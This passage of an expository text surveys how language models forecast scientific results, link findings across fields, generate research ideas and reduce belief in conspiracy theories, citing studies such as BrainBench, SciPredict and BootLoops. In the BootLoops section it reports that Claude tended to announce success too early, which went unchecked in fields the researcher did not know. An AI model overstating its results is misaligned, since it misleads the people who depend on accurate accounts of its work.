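How much a model should withhold also depends on its use. The net score carries a penalty of 1, so a model tuned to maximise it should withhold any claim to which it assigns less than a 50% chance of being true. It would withhold every candidate in the example above, where one in ten was a discovery. Such candidates are worth stating only if a wrong one does less than a ninth as much harm as a right one does good, which is the ratio g/(1 − g) again. A patient asking about a drug dose and a chemist with an automated laboratory should therefore want the same model to behave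 quite differently.

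## Predicting the results of experiments

Scientists usually have more experiments in mind than they can run, so good forecasts of the results would help them choose. A model cannot recall the result of a new experiment, because no training document contains it, so it has to infer the most likely result from similar work in its training data. On one test of this ability, models comfortably beat specialists. On another, both models and specialists got only about one question in five right. Much of the difference comes from how the testers posed the questions.

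### Choosing between two abstracts

The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a substantially different result. For example, if the original reported that mice without a certain protein show stronger signals between two brain regions, the neuroscientist would change "stronger" to "weaker" and edit any later sentence that gave the answer away. A person taking the test reads both versions and picks the one they think is real.

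Luo and colleagues tested the models by likelihood scoring, taking the version with the lower perplexity as the model's prediction. The two versions share nearly all their words, so their perplexities are usually close. If a model assigns the original version of a 300-token abstract 55 times the probability of the altered one, the perplexities differ by only about 1.3%, for instance 8.00 against 8.11.

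The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Guessing gets 50%, so correcting for it, as with the multiple-choice tests earlier, puts the models at about 63% and the neuroscientists at about 27%. Counting only answers from neuroscientists in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the abstract raised the human average only to 66.2%. Every model beat the human average in all five subfields, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones.

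Base models beat their chat-tuned versions by about 3 percentage points, so the ability must come from pretraining. Luo and colleagues suspect that tuning a model for conversation hinders its scientific inference. But tuning also distorts the probabilities that likelihood scoring relies on, so a chat-tuned model may score lower without having lost the knowledge. Further training a 7-billion-parameter base model on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience raised its score by another 3 points.

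### Memory, wording and hindsight

A model that had seen the original abstract in training would assign it a lower perplexity even if it could not predict the experiment's result. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared each passage's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a passage is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

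This check could easily miss an abstract that a model had read once, because where the researchers knew a model's training data, articles in that data got much the same scores as articles outside it. As a better safeguard, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, excluding the test abstracts and all preprints, and it still beat the experts. The main models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have circulated before the models' training ended.

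The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have relied heavily on the rest of the abstract, not just on any awkward wording in the altered sentences. Their scores also fell when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield, so they were evidently using details of the particular study as well as general knowledge of the field.

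However, 81% probably overstates how well these models would do on experiments that nobody has run yet, because they used the whole abstract. Scientists write the opening of an abstract after they know the result, and they tend to frame the question so that the result answers it. A plan for an experiment contains no such hints. The comparison with the neuroscientists is still fair, since they saw the same openings.

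A later experiment makes it clearer what the test measures. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience articles. They trained some on normal text and others on the same text with its characters reversed, and tested the second group on reversed abstracts. The smallest models, with 124 million parameters, roughly matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. The models trained on reversed text did at least as well as those trained on normal text.

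The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and in principle that product is the same whichever end one starts from. But a model that reads backwards processes the conclusion before the methods, so it can't be working forwards from the set-up to the outcome. BrainBench therefore seems to measure how well a result fits the text around it. People apparently judge this differently, because neuroscientists and models mostly had difficulty with different abstracts. In the original study, the correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Luo and colleagues point out that models and experts therefore complement each other, and that combining their judgements gives more accurate predictions than either alone.

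The small models also complicate the case for breadth, because they beat neuroscientists after reading widely in neuroscience and nothing else. Bradley Love, who worked on both studies, took the BrainBench result as a sign that much of science conforms to patterns already in the literature, according to eWeek's *BrainBench* (2024).

### Simulating people in survey experiments

Social scientists often test a message by showing it to a random half of a survey sample and comparing the two halves' answers. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 such survey experiments, which measured 469 effects in nationally representative American samples totalling 119,330 participants. The plans for all 70 were registered in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

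The researchers had GPT-4, a chat-tuned model, answer in place of the participants. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that the prompt described the study and gave a fictional participant's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. If the simulated people who saw a message averaged 4.6 on a seven-point scale and those who didn't averaged 4.2, the predicted effect would be 0.4 points.

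These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. A correlation that high means the predictions account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so the model can't simply have memorized the results. Pretraining had presumably given it knowledge of many similar studies.

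A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, because a forecaster who doubled every effect would still score a perfect 1. GPT-4 did overestimate effects, roughly by a factor of two according to taz, and so did human forecasters. This matters little for choosing the most promising of ten messages, but someone using the forecasts to plan a study would recruit too few participants, because an effect half the expected size takes about four times as many people to detect.

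The correlations were lower on a second dataset of 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once and together measured 606 effects. Pooled expert forecasts were about as accurate as the model's on this dataset. Part of the drop may be because the model has to rank many attempts to achieve the same thing within a megastudy, and these differ much less than the treatments in 70 unrelated experiments. Across those experiments, the model can raise its correlation by predicting that some kinds of treatment affect people much more than others.

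Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found similar accuracy in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.07, even though it was also trained on an enormous amount of text. Training on the literature evidently isn't enough for a model to forecast results in words, but OpenAI changed too much between the two models for us to tell what made the difference.

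Critics of the 2026 study have mostly worried about how people will use such predictions. According to taz, Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich, fears a degenerative process in which simulated results feed into the data behind the next simulations. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, warns that predicting people's responses is different from understanding people. That difference would matter most in a situation unlike any in the literature, where a model has no familiar pattern to follow.

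### Forecasts without a ready-made answer

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) sets models a much harder task. Its 405 questions come from experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025 so that the results would postdate the models' training. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements, and the model must predict what happened. Forty per cent of the questions offer three or four options. Another 32% require a written answer, which a second model grades against an expert's criteria, and the remaining 28% require a number that must fall within a set range.

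Fifteen models answered the questions without web search and scored between 14% and 26%. Most were outcome-trained, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a few were chat-tuned, such as Llama 3.3. Specialists, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, scored about 20% on questions in their own subfields. Guessing on every multiple-choice question and failing all the others would give a score of 10–13%, assuming each multiple-choice question has one right option, so the weakest models barely did better than guessing.

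The study didn't include base models, but a base model that had to write out its answers would probably do no better than the outcome-trained models, which found the questions very hard. Greater reasoning skill helped less than one might expect. The correlation between models' scores on SciPredict and Humanity's Last Exam was 0.46, so exam performance accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in SciPredict scores. The chat-tuned DeepSeek-V3 forecast better than its low exam score would suggest, while the outcome-trained o3, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast worse than theirs would. Outcome training seems to have improved exam answers more than forecasts, though fifteen models are too few to be sure.

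Models also left much of their knowledge unused. Experts had listed the background facts relevant to each question, and adding this list to the prompt raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. Each model's knowledge already included more than 70% of these facts. Removing the already known facts from the list usually lowered accuracy again, so reminders helped even when the information wasn't new.

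In the patent experiment described earlier, a model did better after answering basic questions itself, but most models did worse on SciPredict after writing their own background notes. This may be because explaining what a component does is fairly easy, while most of the difficulty in predicting an experiment's result is deciding which of many facts will determine it. Sehwag and colleagues also conclude that models have trouble identifying which knowledge is relevant.

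### Forecasting machine learning experiments

AI developers are particularly interested in forecasting machine learning experiments, because models now propose them much faster than anyone can run them. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test based on eight old contests from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Three models were given a working program for each contest and proposed 288 changes. Half were meant to improve the program's score, and half were plausible changes that the model expected to worsen it. The same models then carried out the changes as agents to get the true results.

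Five outcome-trained models predicted the new scores from the task, the existing code and the proposed change, without running anything. After dropping failed runs and unusable answers, Bansal and colleagues had 269 changes to compare:

| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Slope | Right direction | Gain from its top choice, as a share of the best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
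| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

The last column estimates the average gain from the change a model ranks highest, as a fraction of the gain from the best change. Both gains are measured from the average change. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, this fraction should be √R², which for Claude Opus 5.5 is √0.49, or 0.70. Ranking ideas this way would save a good deal of computing time but would still miss many of the best ones.

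The slope in the table shows how much the predicted change grows with the real one. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. Any uncertain forecaster will appear to do this, because some of what makes a result extreme is unpredictable. Someone using the forecasts needs to know how large the real change is, on average, for a given prediction. The slope for that relationship is R² divided by the slope in the table, which is 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and between about 0.6 and 0.7 for the others. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the real one averaged about 0.8. By this measure, the models overstated the changes, as GPT-4 did in social science, but by less.

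Individual forecasts could be very good or very bad. In one contest, the task was to predict which requests for a free pizza had succeeded, and one proposed change gave the program information on whether the data named the person who gave the pizza. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. Kimi K3 predicted that the same change would do harm. In a contest on recognising dog breeds, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that a tighter constraint on the classifier would lower the score by 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00.

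More reasoning helped the three strongest models. R² for Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, so the model had over two-thirds of its predictive power with little reasoning. Some of that power could come from having read about these contests, which are old and much discussed, although no document contained the results of these particular changes. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so random variation between training runs also limited how well any forecaster could do.

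### Why the scores differ so much

A large part of the gap comes from the form of the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of 82% of the machine learning changes, and models picked the right abstract 81% of the time, but both tasks had only two possible answers. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions, nearly every model's accuracy fell, although the experiments were the same. Accuracy was generally lowest on questions that asked for a number.

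The grading method also affects how accurate models appear. GPT-4's social science forecasts were about twice too large but correlated strongly with the actual results. Many of them would have failed under SciPredict's rule that a number must fall within a set range. Models might therefore look much better at predicting physics and chemistry if they only had to say whether a quantity would rise or fall. SciPredict also had experts describe each set-up without giving away the answer, which should remove most of the hindsight in a finished abstract.

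Accuracy also varies by subject, probably because results follow familiar patterns more in some fields than in others. Chemistry was the hardest part of SciPredict for most models and for the specialists, who got 9% right in it, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics. In the machine learning contests, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation in results for a program that detects abusive comments but only 39% for one that recognises dog breeds. Luo and colleagues expect such forecasts to work less well in mathematics, which depends more on strict deduction.

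A forecaster that relies on familiar patterns will tend to be wrong about surprising results, which are often the most valuable. Luo and colleagues note that if a model confidently predicts a result, scientists may see the finding as a small advance. They also worry that scientists will drop a study because a model predicts it will fail, even though the prediction may reflect a gap or mistake in the literature.

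The studies also seem to disagree about whether a model's confidence indicates which of its forecasts to trust. On BrainBench, Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the size of the perplexity gap between the two abstracts, and every model was more accurate when the gap was larger. The gap is therefore useful for ranking forecasts by reliability, but this result doesn't establish full calibration. SciPredict instead asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and their accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave.

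Sehwag and colleagues used ratings partly because companies often don't reveal their models' probabilities. The models they tested were all tuned, and tuned models can be overconfident even though their probabilities still contain a usable signal. Neither study tried both measures on the same forecasts, so the poor ratings on SciPredict don't prove that the models' probabilities lack this signal.

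The specialists' ratings were much more informative. The specialists rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Their overall accuracy was only 20%, so at most about a fifth of their answers were in the most predictable group. The models also did better on the questions that specialists considered predictable. A laboratory could therefore have its scientists choose which questions to give a model, even if they couldn't answer those questions better than the model.

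## Finding connections between fields

A model can forecast an experiment's result only after someone has thought of the experiment. A model trained on many fields might also suggest what to test, by connecting findings from specialists who never read each other's work. Researchers were finding such connections in published papers long before language models existed, using much simpler methods.

### Links that nobody had written down

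In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might treat Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. One group of papers suggested that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another linked viscous blood to Raynaud's. The two groups did not cite each other, so someone who read only one group would have missed the connection. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a classic example of literature-based discovery, the use of computational methods to find links between apparently unrelated bodies of research.

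Like the question about Russ's spouse, Swanson's link joins two facts through a bridge, in this case blood viscosity. But the question about Russ includes the starting point and the relations to follow, while someone looking for a new treatment knows only the disease and has to find both the bridge and the treatment. One way is to list everything that papers associate with Raynaud's, list the substances that affect each of those things, and cross out any substance that papers already discuss together with Raynaud's. With 50 associated things and 100 substances for each, up to 5,000 candidates remain.

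Most of these connections will be worthless, because such links don't chain together reliably. For example, fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or viscous blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing it. Swanson's argument justified running a trial but could not replace one. He-Yueya and colleagues add that existing systems for literature-based discovery often can't handle the volume of modern research, and that some produce ranked lists of links rather than the clear hypothesis a scientist needs.

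In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) looked for connections without using explicit chains. They trained a small model on abstracts to predict which words appear near each other, a task distantly related to language model pretraining. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers then looked for compounds whose numbers were close to those of "thermoelectric", a term for materials that turn heat into electricity. When they used only abstracts from before a given year, compounds that other scientists later reported as thermoelectrics tended to rank higher.

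Neither method involves a system with goals. People chose the disease and the property, and the rest was counting and comparing. The materials result may look a little better than it is, because scientists tend to try compounds that resemble known ones, so a ranking based on resemblance will partly predict what they try. Still, if word statistics can do this much, a model trained on trillions of words should do far more.

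### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put that expectation to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a question that Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* reprints. Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

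The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, had joked in 2023 that they probably had and "we just haven't asked them," but he later thought this less clear. The experiments on combining facts partly support the joke, since a model can store two related facts without connecting them. But asking is hard, because a question that names both fish oil and Raynaud's already contains most of the discovery.

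Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* suggests that language models lack the background thinking that people do without trying. People keep thinking in the shower, for example, and sometimes connect two ideas. A language model computes nothing between requests, and its parameters don't change with experience. Gwern proposes a loop that repeatedly draws pairs of concepts from memory. One model looks for a non-obvious link between the two concepts, a second model discards the uninteresting links, and the loop adds the rest to the memory for use in later pairs. Gwern expects few useful links and therefore a substantial cost, which the essay calls a "daydreaming tax".

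Such a loop is hardly an agent by the definition used so far, because a fixed program determines each step and the model only answers the question it is given. If the loop worked, it would be a good example of breadth of knowledge producing discoveries without goals.

The results would depend heavily on the critic, though, because valuable links are rare. Suppose one random pair in 10,000 has a valuable link, and the critic passes 90% of the valuable links and only 1% of the rest. Out of a million pairs, it would pass 90 valuable links and about 10,000 worthless ones, so a scientist would have to read more than a hundred suggestions, on average, to find a good one. If the critic passed only 0.01% of the worthless ones, nearly half of the suggestions would be valuable. A better generator would also help.

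The software developer Sean Goedecke had been trying to build something similar and found even the generator difficult. He gave models two ideas and asked what connects them, but this did not work well with any model he tried, including the outcome-trained o3 and the chat-tuned GPT-4.1. This is unsurprising because a fluent writer can connect any two things, so a model asked for a connection will tend to give one whether or not it is worth having.

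Much of the progress in AI has also come since Patel asked the question. Matthew Schwartz, in *Claude-shaped science* (2026), acknowledges that models are now solving long-standing problems, and cites a conjecture in discrete geometry that an OpenAI model disproved. This shows that language models can make discoveries. It doesn't tell us much about why so much memorised knowledge had not been enough to produce them, as Patel asked, because today's strongest models have also had a great deal of outcome training.

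### Searching pairs of fields

Searching random pairs of concepts wastes most of the effort. In June 2026 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a more directed search on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He attributes most of his contributions to applying knowledge from one field to problems in another. Someone who knows N fields can look at N(N − 1)/2 intersections between them, so each new field is worth more than the last. He credits this with making him more productive as he has aged.

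Hanson thinks academics neglect these intersections for social reasons. Each field has an expert version of its ideas and a simpler public version, and people in a second field will reject the expert version if it differs from the public one they know. The organisers of a conference on two fields invite the most prestigious people from each, who have seldom worked on the combination. As a result, he argues, different fields hold beliefs that contradict each other, and nobody is responsible for noticing. He proposes using language models to take pairs of distant fields, check for conflicts between what they have learned about each, replace the conflicting views with consistent ones, and repeat.

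Searching every pair of fields for connections is practical for a model. SuperGPQA, the test described earlier, divides graduate study into 285 disciplines, which make 285 × 284 / 2 = 40,470 pairs. A polymath who knows ten fields has only 45 pairs to compare. If a model wrote 10,000 tokens about each of the 40,470 pairs, the total would be about 400 million tokens, roughly one eighty-thousandth of what DeepSeek's largest model was trained on.

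A real contradiction between two fields is always worth finding, because conflicting claims about the same thing can't both be right, whereas most links between fields are trivial. But real contradictions are hard to tell from two uses of the same word. "Efficiency" means different things to an economist and an engineer, and a model could fill thousands of pages with false conflicts like this. The model would also have to decide which side is wrong, and its training data may well contain more of the public version of each field than the expert one. Hanson gives no worked example of a model finding and resolving a contradiction. He allows that models may not yet reason well enough, but recommends trying.

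A pair of disciplines is also a very coarse unit. Pharmacology and vascular medicine are one pair, but each contains thousands of findings, and a model that used its 10,000 tokens on the best-known ones would never mention fish oil.

### What experts thought of generated ideas

In several studies, specialists judged ideas that models proposed. None directly tested links between distant fields, but they did test whether models can propose new ideas and judge their quality.

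Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had experts in language processing review ideas from a model and from other experts without knowing the source of each. The system used the chat-tuned Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could retrieve papers. It wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarizes the early studies less cautiously, as finding that models' ideas are often less feasible.

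Only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were distinct. The automatic ranking agreed with human reviewers 53.3% of the time, almost as often as the reviewers agreed with each other (56.1%). Because reviewers disagree so often, averaging many reviews can reveal a difference between two groups of ideas, but a single review is very weak evidence about a single idea.

The same team then tested whether the ideas were as good in practice as they looked. Each of 43 researchers carried out one randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 24 came from the model and took 94 hours each on average, while 19 came from experts and took 113. Another 58 reviewers judged the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas, which closed the gap, and on many measures the experts' ideas scored higher. *Modeling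 Authentic Research Trajectories* describes how the team ruled out the explanation that the researchers had changed the ideas while carrying them out, which meant that the ideas themselves were worse than they had sounded.

This was a small experiment in one field, with a model that is now old, but it shows why a novelty rating is poor evidence of a discovery. An idea can seem original because nobody has tried it, but experts may have skipped it because they can see it won't work. Testing ideas also takes a long time. At 94 hours each, testing one idea from each of the 40,470 pairs of disciplines would take about 1,900 years of full-time work.

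Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey across more sciences in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They extracted the central puzzle and its background from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, removed the authors' own hypotheses, and had 26 models propose new ones. Nineteen were chat-tuned, five were reasoning models, and two were agents that could search the web. The researchers then sent each paper's authors five of the proposed hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

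The average ratings were middling in every field and lowest in social science, where scientists rated the ideas less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in other fields did. This is surprising, given that GPT-4 forecast the results of survey experiments well. Perhaps a model can predict how Americans usually respond to a message but not which theory a sociologist would find worth testing. Bao and colleagues suggest that a model has no consensus to imitate in fields with several competing interpretations.

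The chat-tuned models also kept proposing much the same ideas as one another. Reasoning models proposed more varied ideas, and Bao and colleagues found that size alone did not explain this. They did not have base models generate ideas, so we can't tell from the study whether the uniformity comes from pretraining or chat tuning. The answer matters for any search based on breadth, because a thousand samples are of little use if they contain only fifty distinct ideas.

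Every model proposed fewer null hypotheses than the scientists did. A null hypothesis claims that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Bao and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the training text. Scientists rarely publish failures, and much of what they know about dead ends exists only in notebooks and conversation. So if three laboratories tried a promising combination of ideas from different fields and gave up without publishing, a model trained on every published paper will still rate it as promising.

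When a scientist rated one idea a point more probable than another, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher on average, compared with 0.13 for a point of feasibility and 0.12 for a point of novelty. Scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, even when the ratings were equal. An outsider's idea from a distant field would seem both less probable and less like their own, so their low enthusiasm doesn't prove that the idea is bad. Hanson would probably call this the resistance he described.

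### Can a model tell which ideas are good?

Gwern's critic needs to rate hypotheses as these scientists did, and Bao and colleagues tested whether a model could do this in their place. For pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, they checked how often an automatic judge preferred the one the scientist had rated higher. They also tuned small models on the scientists' ratings.

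| Agreement with the scientist (%) | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ratings, biology | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Tuned on ratings, social science | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general model of human preferences | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, an agent with web search | 43 | 41 | 55 |

The agent scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on two measures, probably because it gave nearly everything a similar, fairly good mark, and ties counted as misses. For comparison, two peer reviewers of the same conference papers preferred the same one about 61% of the time.

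Likelihood scoring with base models did no better. Bao and colleagues averaged the perplexity that four base models with about 7 billion parameters gave to each hypothesis, on the theory that more surprising text should be more novel. But nonsense is also surprising, and the result was close to chance. Base models of that size had beaten neuroscientists at picking the real abstract in BrainBench, so a kind of score that works well for identifying what fits the literature can still be useless for finding new ideas that scientists will value.

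The tuned models in the table show that scientists' taste follows patterns that a model can learn from a few thousand examples. SciMuse (*PNAS*, 2026) provides further evidence. It used published papers and the chat-tuned GPT-4 to write more than 4,400 ideas for particular scientists, and over 100 research group leaders rated how interesting they found them. A small network trained on the ratings could predict interest, and a language model could rank the ideas without seeing any ratings. But agreement with today's scientists is a limited target, because a model that learns their taste will also learn their reluctance to adopt ideas unlike their own.

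He-Yueya and colleagues compared models' ideas with those of real papers instead of asking for opinions. They collected 17,839 papers and used a model to identify, for each one, two earlier papers whose ideas it combined. They then gave the models under test only summaries of the two earlier papers and asked them to write the main idea of the later one. Gemini 3 Pro scored each attempt from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea. On 60 attempts, its scores correlated well (0.76) with those of two doctoral students.

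Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering, averaged 4.75, which on the judge's scale means roughly the right topic without the central contribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are far larger and must know far more, but they scored about the same. Their extra breadth seems to have added almost nothing here, even though many of the test papers came out before these models' knowledge cutoffs and the models may have read some of the answers.

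Training the small model to imitate the real ideas directly had helped only slightly, but outcome training helped a good deal. He-Yueya and colleagues rewarded the model for similarity to the real idea, using a different judge during training, and it scored 35% above Gemini 3 Pro. All the training papers were about language processing, but the model also improved in physics, economics and other fields. It had evidently learned something general about combining two papers, or at least about what the combination usually looks like when a model summarises it.

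This problem is easier than Swanson's because someone had already chosen the right pair of papers, out of about 159 million possible pairs in a collection of 17,839. The score also measures how closely an answer matches the idea that researchers actually had, so a model that proposed a better way to combine the same two papers would get a low score.

### One method in eighteen fields

The most ambitious attempt to use a model's breadth across the sciences is BootLoops, a toolkit that uses Anthropic's Claude models. Its developer, Matthew Schwartz, is a physicist at Harvard and a visiting researcher at Anthropic. The project provides little evidence about pretraining alone, because Claude is also trained on outcomes and, in this project, it read papers, wrote and ran code, and analysed data.

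In December 2025 Schwartz worked with Claude much as a supervisor works with a graduate student. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, he found it about twenty times as fast as a good student, but he had to correct its writing and redirect it when it reached dead ends. The following summer he instead looked for problems that suited Claude, which he calls "Claude-shaped". Unlike most scientific problems, these call for wide knowledge, mathematics and programming, and have answers that someone can check exactly.

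The first such problem came from his own field. Physicists who study particle collisions evaluate difficult integrals, and Claude read the relevant papers and wrote software to solve a family of these integrals. It computed 30, of which 15 were new. Similar mathematics turns up in many other sciences, so the system then searched other disciplines for unsolved problems with the same structure. After three months, Schwartz and his collaborators had 36 manuscripts in 18 fields.

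Hanson's search compares every field with every other, which takes 40,470 comparisons. Starting from one method and asking where else it applies takes at most 285. This approach also has a natural test, which is whether the equations match. But it can only find problems the method already fits.

Some of the results are pure calculation. A preprint with the evolutionary biologist Scott Edwards used the toolkit to show that two patterns of descent among humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have exactly the same probability. Earlier methods could not establish this precisely, according to UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*. Another preprint proposes better thresholds for rating American Medicare insurance plans, which the authors think could have saved taxpayers about $1 billion from 2025 to 2027.

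Other projects relied more on patience than on an equation shared between fields. An analysis of 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations found evidence of gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one. AI agents compiled a database of stress and tone in more than 6,000 languages, over eight times the size of the largest earlier one. An AI data editor checked the replication files of 4,452 economics papers. These projects may well be useful, but they show what a tireless and widely read assistant can do with data, which is different from noticing a connection between fields.

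Claude was much worse at judging which connections mattered. Schwartz describes many of its early ones as technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one finding about forests would probably "be met with a shrug", and then helped him turn it into a better model of how trees live and grow. Claude also tended to announce success too early. Schwartz could catch this in physics, but according to NDTV Profit, he admitted that in unfamiliar fields he tended just to agree with it. The project therefore needed specialists to tell real advances from overstated ones, as well as to polish the results.

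UA.News reports that the toolkit also leans towards older and frequently cited research, which may narrow the range of problems it finds. That matters because the links most likely to be new are in papers that few people cite.

Thirty-six manuscripts in three months is a remarkable rate, but specialists in each field will need time to decide how many of them matter. The case suggests that Patel's intuition was partly right. A system trained on many fields does find connections nobody had made when someone directs it to look for them, but only some of those connections are interesting.

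### A growing queue of untested ideas

If models make ideas easy to generate, research becomes limited by later steps, such as testing them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

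The scientists reported more insights from across fields, which is some evidence that breadth is already useful in ordinary work. They also reported a shift towards safer questions. Both findings are impressions from people who use a mixture of chatbots, coding assistants and specialised scientific models, so the survey doesn't show how much of either effect comes from a language model's general knowledge. A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily a bad sign either, since a laboratory with more to choose from might choose better.

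A laboratory still has to choose which ideas to test. Suppose it can test ten a month and one idea in ten is right, as in the earlier example of nine errors per discovery. If it picks at random, it will make about one discovery a month whether a model sends it ten ideas or a thousand. If a forecast or a specialist's judgement could raise the share of good ideas among those it tests to one in five, it would make about two.

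## Persuading people with facts

A fact that everyone in a field already knows can persuade someone who has never heard it, even though it won't lead a scientist to a discovery. Suppose a man thinks NASA faked the moon landings. He mentions the flag that seems to flutter, the missing stars in the photographs and the radiation he thinks should have killed the crew. A good reply requires some knowledge of mechanics, photography and radiation physics. Few people could explain all three on the spot, but a language model can answer each objection as it comes up.

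A chatbot could also persuade people for reasons that have little to do with broad knowledge. It might tailor its message to details about the listener, such as age or political party. Or its developers might have trained it or filtered its replies to make it as persuasive as possible.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe a theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a chat-tuned model, then argued against the theory by responding to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who was 80% sure would end up about 64% sure. The effect lasted at least two months, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and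 none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, called the study an important step forward. But he pointed out that most participants still believed the theory afterwards, and thought the needs that had drawn them to it remained.

Later experiments tested why the conversations work. *Just the facts* tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, again with GPT-4. The effect persisted in most versions, and the paper attributes it to the factual counter-evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, with 955 people, that the method still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, so deference to a machine can't be the main explanation.

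The facts need not come from pretraining. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. People who discussed conspiracy theories about the attempt with a model believed them less, by 0.38 standard deviations, than people who read a fact sheet or chatted about something else. No model could have learned about the attempt in pretraining, so it must have got the details another way, such as through the prompt. Pretraining could still have supplied general knowledge and the ability to use the details in an argument.

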